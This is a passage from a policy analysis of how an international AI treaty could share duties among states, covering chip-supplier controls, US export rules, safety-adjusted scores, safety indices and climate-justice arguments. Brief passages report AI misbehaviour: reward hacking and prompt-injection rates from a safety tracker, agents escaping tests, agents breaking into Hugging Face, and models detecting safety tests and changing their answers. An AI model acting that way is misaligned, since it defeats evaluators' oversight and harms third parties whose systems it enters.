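The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 requires an exporting government to refuse a sale if it knows that the weapons would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. Otherwise, the government must assess the risk of serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, consider ways to reduce that risk, and refuse if an overriding risk remains. It must also keep records for at least ten years and take steps to prevent the weapons from being diverted.

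These duties can apply to a country that is only one link in a supply chain run by others. In 2024 a Dutch appeals court found a clear risk of serious violations and ordered the government to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel. The next year the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the decision was the government's to make, but told it to reassess the export licence.

The treaty covers conventional arms and their parts, so it does not cover AI chips. It also does not make exporters pay for the damage their weapons do. An AI treaty on this model would require D to check and refuse exports, but not to pay a share of common costs.

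Campaigners against fossil fuels want producers to do more. The proposed Fossil Fuel Non-Proliferation Treaty would have states stop expanding extraction and phase it out. A 2024 New York law would make large oil, gas and coal companies pay a total of $75 billion over 25 years, split according to the emissions from their products, though it faces challenges in court. In its 2025 climate opinion, the International Court of Justice said that a state may commit a wrongful act by failing to protect the climate, including through fossil-fuel production or the granting of exploration licences.

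A charge on producers makes sense for oil because people burn nearly all of it, and each barrel releases a known amount of carbon dioxide. AI chips are more like steel in this respect, since the same type of chip can train a frontier model or rank advertisements. In 2024 the UK Supreme Court held that planners must consider the emissions from burning the oil from a new well, but it contrasted oil with steel, which manufacturers can turn into many different products.

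Restricting supply probably works better for chips than for oil. If one oil exporter stops selling, others can pump more, but no company could quickly replace TSMC or ASML. The comparison with oil is therefore a stronger argument for requiring chip suppliers to control sales than for charging them per unit sold.

### What AI experts thought

Experts also assign suppliers less responsibility than developers, at least on average. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts from 37 countries rated 24 AI risks in a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. On a five-point scale of responsibility for addressing the risks, developers of general-purpose AI got median ratings of 4 to 5 for nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies got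 similar ratings for most.

Saeri and colleagues describe the responsibility of infrastructure providers, the companies that supply compute, cloud services or data, as "comparatively low". But they also say that these providers, along with deployers and users, have moderate to high responsibility across many risks. The second description is harder to reconcile with exempting suppliers.

The study is weak evidence about states. Experts rated types of organisation, so the Dutch government would count among the governance actors with high responsibility, while a cloud company in Amsterdam would be an infrastructure provider. Companies that make chips or lithography machines had no separate category. Each rating also combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so a low rating could mean that experts thought suppliers did little to cause harm, that they could do little about it, or that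 somebody else should act first. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the three, and that disagreement about infrastructure providers is largely a disagreement about values that more data would not resolve.

### A share of the bill or a duty to control

Supplier states may owe a share of the common burden. They profit from the sales, know roughly what the most powerful chips are for, and could stop selling. Assigning them a share would also give their governments a stake in reducing the risk.

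But an indispensable supplier can pass much of a charge on to its customers, because they have nowhere else to buy. A and B would then pay part of D's charge through higher chip prices, on top of their own charges. A treaty could achieve the same result more simply by charging A and B for the compute they use.

The other conclusion is that suppliers owe only control duties, because they control the supply. D would license exports of advanced chips, check who would use them and for what, and register each chip. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, include an international chip registry among their policy options, although they do not all favour it. In a simple version, the manufacturer would give each chip an identity number and each owner would report any sale or move. Inspectors could then compare the registry with the chips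 they found in a data centre. The registry would also provide some of the information needed to count compute by host or owner.

TSMC makes nearly all the leading chips, so most entries could start with that one company. Chips made in China for Huawei would need a second source. Taiwan's status is a legal difficulty because it is not a UN member and most governments do not recognise it as a state. It could join a treaty under another description, as it did in 2002 when it joined the World Trade Organization as a "separate customs territory".

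The case for giving suppliers control duties seems stronger than the case for making them pay a share of the bill. Suppliers can clearly restrict supply, whereas their share of responsibility can jump from 55 to 87 per cent when negotiators add four countries to a list. A supplier that refused to check its customers would have a weaker case for exemption from payment, and the treaty could charge it. But control duties are not necessarily cheaper. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), a proposed American law restricting ASML's business in China puts up to $9 billion of sales at risk. If a treaty required similar losses for everyone's benefit, the Netherlands could reasonably ask the other parties to share the cost.

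### American export policy in late 2026

The United States already imposes control duties on suppliers at home and abroad. Its November 2026 rule limits remote access for Chinese companies. According to Holland & Knight, the rule also requires manufacturers and packaging firms anywhere in the world to have a licence to transfer certain advanced chips, unless the designer is on an approved or authorised list.

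The same rule removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, that scheme also covered exports of some models' trained parameters, so American policy now focuses more narrowly on hardware. The new rule is a precedent for how to control chips, but BIS (2026) gives its purpose as national security, so it is not evidence that Washington accepts a duty to the rest of the world.

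Congress may go further. In early December, people familiar with the negotiations said that leaders of both houses had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). None of the three was law at that point.

- The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
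- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but then said that it would require some foreign cloud customers to use its own tracking software.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking tools to China, and would direct the administration to apply American controls to foreign companies if talks failed. A late change would let toolmakers service restricted machines in China with American permission, where an earlier version banned it.

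The administration had been allowing case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell. Nvidia has since said that it stopped these sales.

### Choices made under American pressure

Supplier duties could burden the Netherlands or Taiwan for decisions that Washington partly made. IO+ reports that in 2019 the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute. The government extended the restrictions to the best DUV machines in 2023. The MATCH Act would give allies 150 days to match American rules, according to IO+, or eight months, according to Hindustan Times.

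IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that this time the Dutch government has formally rejected the US bill, the MATCH Act. The government told Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). Complying with the bill could also expose ASML to heavy penalties in China, which adopted decrees in 2026 against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

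Taiwan and the Netherlands also have little freedom to stop supplying the United States. Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, and ASML's machines contain American technology, which gives Washington leverage over the Dutch government. A contribution score that assumed either government could simply cut off American developers would overstate that government's freedom to act.

The objection does not excuse every sale. Nobody forced ASML to sell so many DUV machines to China, whose share of the company's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. The objection is also stronger against charging states for past contributions than against giving them duties to control future exports. A treaty would at least give the Netherlands a vote on the rules, which it does not have when Congress writes them. Where the United States decides through its own law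 who may buy a Dutch machine or a Taiwanese chip, the treaty could hold it responsible for that decision.

Suppliers would still want protection from selective enforcement. The United States pressed the Dutch to restrict ASML while letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A treaty would need to apply the same licensing rules to American and foreign suppliers, and no government should be able to sell exemptions.

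## Adjusting the measure for safety law and developer practice

A government that supervises its developers closely will object to any score that only counts activity, because developers that use the same amount of compute can pose different levels of danger. For example, one may test each model for months on a sealed network while another connects its model to the internet on the first day, yet both would get the same score.

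Test results support this objection. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a public tracker that compares how models from different developers behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports results for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a good score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash did it 62.8 per cent of the time. In tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Attackers succeeded against it 2.3 per cent of the time, compared with 94.3 per cent for an open model from Nvidia. All three companies are American, so developers in one country can differ widely, and their order depends on the test.

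### Multiplying activity by danger

The general form of a safety adjustment is:

adjusted score = activity × hazard per unit of activity

In the high-risk case, State A's 70 units of compute carry a cumulative hazard of 0.693 and State B's 30 units carry 0.511. That is about 0.010 per unit for A and 0.017 for B, so a unit of B's compute is about 1.7 times as dangerous as a unit of A's. Suppose good safeguards halve A's hazard and nothing else changes.

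| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | 70% | 30% |
| Share of hazard before the safeguards | 58% | 42% |
| Share of hazard after the safeguards | 40% | 60% |

The global probability of catastrophe falls from 70 to about 58 per cent. B's share of the hazard rises from 42 to 60 per cent, even though B has become no more dangerous. If the two states split a fixed bill of $1 billion in proportion to their shares of the hazard, A pays about $170 million less and B pays that much more. If each state instead pays a fixed fee per unit of hazard, A's payment halves, B's stays the same and the total collected falls. A fixed bill seems unfair to B, but it gives B a strong reason to check whether A's safeguards are real.

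The example assumes that the safeguards halve A's hazard. Nobody has measured the effect of any safeguard on the probability of catastrophe, for the same reason that nobody can measure the probability itself. A developer might show that a filter blocks 95 per cent of requests for help with bioweapons, but the risk falls by less than that if the most capable attackers are the ones who get past it. Negotiators would have to infer the hazard per unit from signs of care, such as laws, company policies, audits and tests.

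### Laws and the capacity to enforce them

Laws are the easiest of these to check, because governments publish them. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Druzin and colleagues object that the EU's AI Act does not directly address the risk of human extinction. But the accompanying code of practice calls for developers to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

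So far, the Commission has mostly asked questions. It made its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their agents escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said companies do report incidents, but that her officials lack an overall picture and learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The procedural rules for fines were still a draft in October (Rijo, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, 2026).

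The Act also has a gap at the testing stage, where a catastrophe might begin. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said that the rules do not apply while a developer is testing a model, unless the model escapes and affects the European market.

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, but some states have their own. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among state laws that are in force or due to take effect. Three bills in Congress would let a new federal regulator block dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), none of the three is law, and most provisions of the strongest bill would take effect only after 18 months.

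The World Internet Conference cites interim measures on generative AI services and a requirement to label AI-generated content among China's rules. Both mostly concern what AI systems show to the public. China's AI Safety Governance Framework discusses loss of control, but it is guidance rather than law.

Counting laws would therefore mix very different kinds of rules. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These rules cover uses such as recruitment, credit checks and medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Delaying rules for such uses hardly affects the risk of catastrophe, but a simple count would still lower the EU's score. A count might also include policies that bind nobody. In a 2026 survey of responsible-AI frameworks, 78 per cent of the cases in the Global South and 42 per cent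 of those in the Global North were non-binding, according to EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

Government safety institutes vary just as much. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported that CnAISDA, China's counterpart to these institutes, had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. It might still matter, since Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the experts behind it could be influencing China's leaders. But a treaty that credited every institute equally would give CnAISDA as much credit as Britain's institute, which tests models.

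### What developers promise and what outsiders can check

Company policies govern dangerous models more directly than laws do, but companies can rewrite them. Of the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026, five had published a safety framework. Four of those five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases because competitors might not pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) comments that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. A state that received a discount for those pledges in 2025 would have kept it in 2026 unless someone had checked the policies again.

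The frameworks also concentrate on preventing accidents. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that they assume prevention will work and give little attention to how developers, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if it failed.

Outside audits should be more reliable, but few exist. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no developer gets a truly independent review of its safety tests, and some pay their outside testers. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using a model widely for a while before some of the external testing finished. Outside review may improve. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. thezvi mentions in *AI #197* that OpenAI will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, outsiders who work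 inside the company. But auditors hired by a developer may be lenient to keep its business.

Government institutes do not have that problem, although they depend on developers for access. Anthropic gave the UK AI Security Institute an early snapshot of a model in 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The value of such access depends on the tests. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, argue that tests should be realistic, sensitive to changes in performance, specific to the risk and scientifically rigorous. They compare three tests of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. In the cheapest, testers show the model the sections of code that contain the planted flaws. If the model still fails, it is probably not dangerous in this respect, but success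 is only weak evidence that it could attack real software. The most realistic test also appears to be the most expensive.

Two states could truthfully report testing every model, even if one uses only the cheap test. Mougan and colleagues conclude that no single metric can rank evaluations and that choosing between them is partly a value judgement. Models may also behave better when they detect that they are being tested. According to the news aggregator *AI safety* (AIAIAI.FYI), OpenAI says its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers.

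### Two safety indices

Parties to a treaty could use an existing index instead of weighing all this evidence themselves. The Future of Life Institute publishes one that covers companies. Its staff collected public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing, up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The earlier scores come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

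| Developer | Home of parent company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | United States | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | United States | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | United States | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.02 | 0.47 |
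| Mistral | France | Not graded | 0.33 |

Mistral came last although it is based in the EU, which has some of the strictest AI laws. xAI scored below two of the three Chinese companies, so an American average would hide its poor result. Some scores also changed a lot in seven months, with DeepSeek's falling by more than half.

The index has serious limits as a measure of hazard, several of which its publishers acknowledge. They cannot verify what companies tell them, and they find it hard to distinguish bad practice from poor disclosure. Companies get credit for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised. In existential safety, the area most relevant to catastrophe, six companies got an F and none scored above D+. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores do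 not certify how safely models perform in use. OpenAI came second overall, yet its agents broke into Hugging Face less than six weeks after evidence collection ended.

The *Global Index for AI Safety* (February 2025 edition), from research institutes in Beijing led by Yi Zeng, gives 40 countries a score out of 100. The index has six parts: the security environment, national institutions, laws and policies, research, international participation, and planning for existential risk. The United States came first with 76.0, followed by Britain with 74.6 and China with 72.7. Peru was last with 15.8.

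Most of these parts reward visible activity. Research scores depend on counts of papers and patents, and participation scores depend on attendance at summits and signatures on declarations. Argentina came 13th, ahead of Italy and India, although it had taken part in none of the ten listed international activities. It got credit for a national AI safety institution, but that body is a unit in the security ministry that uses AI to fight crime. Rankings like this also make good publicity, as when Economy Middle East cited Saudi Arabia's 11th place as evidence of the kingdom's "major strides" in AI.

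Planning for existential risk is the part closest to the treaty's purpose, but it barely distinguishes between governments, because none of the 40 had a plan. The rest of that part comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2024 company grades, with Google DeepMind counted as British. Zeng also sits on the institute's grading panel, so agreement between the two indices would be weaker evidence than it seems.

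The two indices give different results for the United States and China, however. If a treaty assumed that hazard per unit of compute was inversely proportional to a country's score, a unit of Chinese compute would count as about 5 per cent more dangerous than an American one under the country index, but 2.4 times as dangerous under a simple average of the company scores. Neither index was made for this purpose, and a government could choose whichever one suited it.

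### How banks and financial regulators handled the same problem

Bank regulators have used a formula of this kind since 1988. Banks must hold capital, money that can absorb losses, in proportion to their assets, with each type of asset multiplied by a risk weight. Under the original international rules, the weight was 100 per cent for a loan to a company and 50 per cent for a home mortgage, and capital had to equal at least 8 per cent of the weighted total. A bank with $100 billion of company loans therefore needed at least $8 billion of capital.

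A 2004 revision of the Basel capital rules let large banks estimate risks with their own models. A bank that had needed $8 billion of capital for its loans needed only $4 billion if its model halved their risk weight. Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied German loans and found that banks systematically understated their risks, especially when they had more to gain. In 2017 regulators agreed that a bank's own models can't reduce its risk-weighted total below 72.5 per cent of the figure under the standard method. With this floor, the same bank needs at least $5.8 billion.

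Banks understated risk even though supervisors could compare their estimates with thousands of actual defaults. An AI developer's estimate of catastrophe risk has no such check, so treaty parties should rely on it even less.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has officials from other countries evaluate each member. At first they mainly checked its laws and institutions, but a country could pass every recommended law and prosecute nobody. Since 2013, evaluators have scored written rules and effectiveness separately, and they visit the country to see how its authorities use their powers. The two kinds of score can differ widely. The task force reported in 2022 that the share of countries with satisfactory rules had risen from 36 to 76 per cent in a decade, but that many still failed to act effectively.

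An AI treaty could also ask whether a government has inspected a developer or delayed a release. The United States would score higher on this measure than on a count of federal laws. In 2026 its government asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had earlier made Anthropic restrict two models because of their hacking abilities. Without a law, though, the next administration could stop doing this immediately.

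Even the FATF's effectiveness scores do not show how much money laundering a country prevented. AI evaluators would be in a weaker position, because they could record that an authority delayed a model but not whether the delay prevented any harm.

### A discount with a limit

The case for ignoring safety altogether is that any adjustment would be partly guesswork, and states might spend money on documents instead of safeguards. But a score based only on activity gives a government no reason to make its developers safer. The treaty could compromise by starting from activity and allowing a limited discount:

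adjusted score = activity × (1 − discount)

Suppose the maximum discount is 20 per cent, and State A has three developers that use 40, 20 and 10 units. If only the largest qualifies for the full discount, its 40 units count as 32, and A's score falls from 70 to 62. If all three qualify, A's score falls to 56. If A then splits a $1 billion bill with State B in proportion to their scores, and B's score stays at 30, A pays $651 million instead of $700 million. Assessing each developer separately prevents a careful company's practices from earning a discount on a reckless company's units in the same country.

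Limiting the discount reduces the damage if inspectors are wrong, but it also means that a state with effective safeguards may get too little credit. If A's safeguards halved its hazard, for example, a discount of 20 per cent would be too small. The maximum discount would have to be a political choice, because no data exist from which to calculate it.

Only practices that outsiders have verified should count toward a discount. Inspectors might confirm that independent testers saw a model before the developer's own staff used it widely, or test security by trying to steal the model's parameters. To limit costs, they could start with cheap tests and move to harder ones when the results are unclear or worrying, as Mougan and colleagues suggest. A developer that refused access would get no discount, so it would not benefit from secrecy. Slowing down should not earn a discount by itself, since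 one state's restraint can raise the global risk in a race.

A state would get no discount just for passing a safety law, but the law could make a discount last longer. A voluntary practice might need a new check with every major model, while a legally required one might need only a yearly check. If European law made an American developer safer, the discount would still go to the United States, because the score measures the danger from American developers, not who deserves credit for reducing it.

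Mengesha suggests another way to make promises credible. Developers would file plans for what they would do if specified warning signs appeared, and those with good plans could get lighter regulation. They could also post a bond, which they would lose if the signs appeared and they did not act. A treaty could adapt this by charging A the full amount and refunding the discount a year later if inspectors found that its developers had kept their promises. Someone other than the developer would have to decide whether the warning signs had appeared.

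A discount could also increase risk by allowing states to expand their compute. With a 20 per cent discount, A could increase its compute from 70 to 87.5 units and still have a score of 70. If the safeguards did not work, A's hazard would have risen by a quarter. The discount should therefore reduce what a state pays, but not raise any limit on its compute.

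## Past conduct or future risk as the basis for duties

Every score so far has covered a single year. If a treaty also counted earlier years, a state whose firms had trained frontier models for a decade would owe more than one whose firms started last year, even if both now trained the same amount. Most arguments about counting past conduct come from the philosophy of climate change. They apply only partly to AI, because the feared catastrophe has not happened and AI has grown so fast that past activity is tiny compared with current activity.

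### Contributor pays

Shue (1999), in *Global environment and international inequality*, begins with a rule that parents teach their children, to clean up their own mess. His argument has four steps:

1. Rich countries imposed costs on everyone else by damaging the atmosphere.
2. The others never agreed to this.
3. Rich countries kept most of the benefits, so the damage widened an inequality.
4. A party that gains an unfair advantage in this way should carry extra burdens later, at least large enough to cancel the advantage.

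This goes further than the polluter-pays principle that the OECD adopted in 1974, which only requires future prices to cover the costs of pollution.

The second and third steps seem to fit AI, since developers in two countries train nearly all frontier models without asking the rest of the world. The first step is more doubtful, because a risk of catastrophe is not obviously a cost.

Shue answers three common objections, and his answers work differently for AI.

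One objection to basing duties on past conduct is that early factory owners could not have known what carbon dioxide would do. Shue replies that punishing them would be unfair, but holding them responsible would be fair. He argues that saying "I broke it, but I want you to clean it up" treats the other person as a servant. Caney (2010), in *Climate change and the duties of the advantaged*, finds this too harsh on people who could not have known. He would make them pay only if they gained from the harmful activity, and no more than they gained. Governments can hardly claim ignorance about AI. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm.

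Shue responds to the objection that people should not pay for what their great-grandparents did by comparing a child born in Belgium in 1975 with one born in Bangladesh. The Belgian child gets better medical care, food and schooling, largely because of earlier industry, so the generations are connected. Caney still thinks the principle that polluters should pay is incomplete, because dead polluters cannot pay and somebody else must. This problem hardly arises for AI, since most of the people who made the important decisions are alive and many still run the same companies.

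One objection to basing duties on past conduct is that poor countries also gained from the medicines and technology that rich countries developed. Shue answers that they mostly had to pay for them. That answer is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. A state whose firms release them could claim that it has given something back, although many of the people exposed to the risk never use the models.

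### Paying for a risk that came to nothing

Suppose a man plays Russian roulette with a revolver pointed at a sleeping stranger. The chamber is empty, and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say the man did something terribly wrong, but there is no injury for him to compensate. Philosophers disagree about whether he harmed the stranger. Claire Finkelstein has argued that exposing someone to a risk is itself a harm, while Stephen Perry has argued that it is not.

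A firm that trained a dangerous model in 2024 and later deleted it may be in the same position as this man. A treaty could charge the firm's home state for the past risk as if it were an unpaid insurance premium. Suppose the model had a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would have cost other countries $10 trillion. An insurer would have charged at least $10 billion to cover that loss and kept the money when nothing happened, whereas the other countries carried the risk without being paid.

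A past risk that had no lasting effects seems a poor basis for charging a state. The charge would resemble an insurance premium, but an insurer promises to pay if things go wrong, and the other countries made no such promise. The premium would also be impossible to calculate. For a possible loss of $10 trillion, it would be $1 billion if the chance of disaster was 0.01 per cent and $100 billion if it was 1 per cent. A year without a disaster would provide almost no evidence of which probability was right.

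The contributor-pays principle is more convincing where past activity has already burdened others or still poses a danger. Hugging Face, for example, had to deal with a break-in by OpenAI's agents, and governments fund institutes to test foreign companies' models. Some of the danger may also persist. If a firm released a dangerous model two years ago and people still use it, that risk still needs to be reduced, even though no catastrophe has happened.

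### Beneficiary pays

*Give it up for climate change* (Page, 2012) argues that the states that benefit most from activities that cause climate change should bear most of the cost of preventing it. Page calls the most plausible version of this principle "unjust enrichment". It could apply to states that did not cause the problem.

Butt (2014), in *‘A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable’*, defends a similar principle with an example. A woman pays a gardener £1,000 to cut her hedge into the shape of a peacock, but an enemy of hers swaps the instructions and the gardener cuts her neighbour's hedge instead. The neighbour is delighted. He had meant to order the same peacock at the same price but forgot to post the letter. Butt asks whether the neighbour should give her the £1,000.

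Butt thinks the neighbour should pay, though he reports that audiences are sharply divided. Although the neighbour did not choose to receive the peacock, he does choose whether to keep the benefit at her expense. If he condemns the trick, it is inconsistent to refuse to undo its effects when paying would leave him no worse off than if it had never happened. *Should the beneficiaries pay?* (2015) rejects the principle, both for climate change and in general.

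Even if Butt is right about the hedge, his principle requires a wrong and a victim. Selling chips to a careful developer is not wrong, and before a catastrophe there may be no victim to repay. In the four-state example, State D profits from every chip and State C earns rent from its data centres. Butt's argument would apply to that income only if A's or B's developers had acted wrongly and someone had suffered a loss as a result.

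A treaty could tax states on the benefit they get from AI, whether or not they have done anything wrong. Developers' revenue is easier to observe than the risk they create. But much of the benefit goes to users, so a poor country where millions of people rely on a free AI translator would owe more for using it.

### Duties that look forward

Caney applies the ability-to-pay principle to the part of the problem that contributors cannot or should not pay for, which he calls the Remainder. For climate change, the Remainder includes emissions by earlier generations and emissions that poor people need for a decent life. An AI treaty would have a Remainder too, such as the danger from models published by anonymous individuals or released by developers in states outside the treaty.

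Shue shows why a flat rate is a bad way to divide such a cost. In his example, three people have yearly incomes of $9,000, $3,000 and $900, and the poorest needs $750 to survive. If each pays a third, the richest still has $6,000, but the poorest has only $600, which is less than she needs. A rate that rises with income avoids this.

Rich states may object that the Remainder is not their fault. Caney replies that somebody blameless will bear the burden whatever happens. If the rich do not bear it, either the poor will, or nobody will act and the victims will suffer the harm. Of these groups, the rich have the least reason to complain. He would still ask more of those who became rich in ways that endangered the climate, because they cannot claim that they came by their wealth justly. By the same reasoning, a treaty could ask more of a state that grew rich on reckless AI development than of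 an equally rich state that did not.

If states divide costs by ability to pay, they don't need to measure how much each one contributed to the risk. But Caney points out that any plan to prevent harm still requires knowing which activities cause it. A treaty that limited AI training would need some indicator of which training adds to the risk, even if it charged states according to national income.

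Young (2005), in *Responsibility and Global Justice*, offers a different forward-looking argument, using clothes made in sweatshops as her example. The ordinary "liability" model assigns responsibility to those who knowingly caused a harm. It covers a factory boss who beats workers but not the retailers and shoppers whose orders keep the system going. In her "social connection" model, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, without being to blame, and they can only change it by acting together. Those with more power to change the process have more responsibility, and even the victims have some.

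Young's argument fits chip suppliers and hosts fairly well. State D did not train the dangerous model, but it cannot claim to have no connection to it. The argument is less useful for frontier developers. Young turns to shared responsibility because it is often impossible to trace which actions caused which outcomes, whereas a handful of firms build the most capable models and their governments know who they are. Her argument also doesn't determine how much each party owes. She says there is no point in seeking compensation in proportion to contributions that nobody can trace.

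The last option is to give each task to whoever can now reduce the risk most cheaply. Suppose that lowering the global risk by one percentage point would cost D $20 million in lost chip sales, or A $100 million in delayed models. Under this option, D should act. Who should pay is a separate question, because A could reimburse D's $20 million and still save $80 million compared with delaying its own models. Sinden's *Allocating the Costs of the Climate Crisis* makes the same distinction for climate change, arguing that economics can help to decide who should cut emissions but not who should bear the cost.

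If a treaty ignored past conduct completely, governments would lose nothing under it by racing to develop AI until the day it took effect. Negotiators could reduce this problem by announcing early that conduct from a fixed date onward will count toward scores, even if the treaty itself takes years to finish.

### What past AI work leaves behind

Released weights last the longest, because copies of a model do not degrade. Newer models will surpass a released model, but if it can help someone make a pathogen today, it will still be able to in five years. Whether this ability remains dangerous depends on how much defences improve.

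Published methods also last, and other researchers build on them. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. It has stayed in use longer than any model they trained with it. Trained people may work in the field for decades, although often in another country.

Installed chips last only a few years before they fail or cost too much to run. Better methods let an old chip do more dangerous work, but they do the same for every other chip, so they hardly affect each state's share.

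A closed model may leave much less danger behind than a published one, because the direct danger ends if its developer deletes it and nobody has stolen or distilled it. Two states with identical training records can therefore have left very different amounts of danger behind, depending on what their firms published.

### How fast growth erases the past

Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate for frontier language models. If this year's total is 100 units, last year's was 20 and the year before's was 4. The total for all years is 125 units, so this year accounts for 80 per cent of the training ever done. A state that did all the world's training through the year before last and then stopped would account for 5 of the 125 units, or 4 per cent.

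If activity grows g-fold a year, the general formulas are:

- latest year's share = 1 − 1/g
- share of everything older than the last n years = 1/gⁿ

The fivefold rate is for individual models, and national totals may grow more slowly. At 2.5-fold growth, the two shares are 60 and 16 per cent.

Carbon dioxide is different. The blog post *2025 Global Carbon Budget* (2025) puts cumulative human emissions through 2024 at 752 billion tonnes of carbon. That is about 2,755 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, using the conversion factor of 3.664 from Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2025). CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026) puts emissions at 42.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025 and projects 43.3 billion for 2026, which would bring the total to about 2,841 billion tonnes by the end of 2026.

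| Activity | Latest year's share of the total | Share of a state that did everything until two years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, fivefold growth | 80% | 4% |
| Training compute, 2.5-fold growth | 60% | 16% |
| Carbon dioxide | 1.5% | 97% |

The start date, which changed climate shares so much, would therefore hardly matter for training compute. Excusing training done before 2024, when governments might still claim not to have known the danger, would not matter much either. That training makes up only 0.8 per cent of the total to the end of 2026 if compute has grown fivefold a year, and 6.4 per cent if it has grown 2.5-fold a year.

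Counting past training would also protect latecomers much less than counting past carbon emissions does. Suppose a state that has never trained a model starts this year and does 30 per cent of the world's training from then on. If the world's training grows fivefold each year, the state's cumulative share is 24 per cent after one year and nearly 29 per cent after two. A country that began to produce 30 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide would have 0.5 per cent of the cumulative total after one year, and about 7 per cent after 20 if world emissions stayed level.

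This depends on growth continuing. If a treaty froze the world's training at 100 units a year, the cumulative total would reach 625 after five more years, and the latest year would be only 16 per cent of it. Past conduct would therefore count for more under a treaty that succeeded in limiting AI.

### Discounting old activity

A simple total gives a unit of old training the same weight as a new one. A discounted stock lets the weight fall with age:

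stock in year T = Σ activity in year t × r^(T − t)

Here r is the fraction of the danger that remains after each year. If r is 1, the formula gives the simple total, and if r is 0, only the latest year counts. If total annual contributions grow by a factor of g each year, the latest year's share is 1 − r/g, and a state that made all the contributions until two years ago and then stopped has a share of (r/g)².

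One way to choose r is by algorithmic efficiency, the rate at which better training methods save compute. If methods improve threefold in a year, last year's units get a weight of a third. Estimates of the yearly gain run from about threefold to about sixtyfold, depending on the method analysts use, but the difference matters little here.

| Yearly efficiency gain | r | Latest year, fivefold growth | Stopped two years ago, fivefold growth | Latest year, 2.5-fold growth | Stopped two years ago, 2.5-fold growth |
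|---|---|---|---|---|---|
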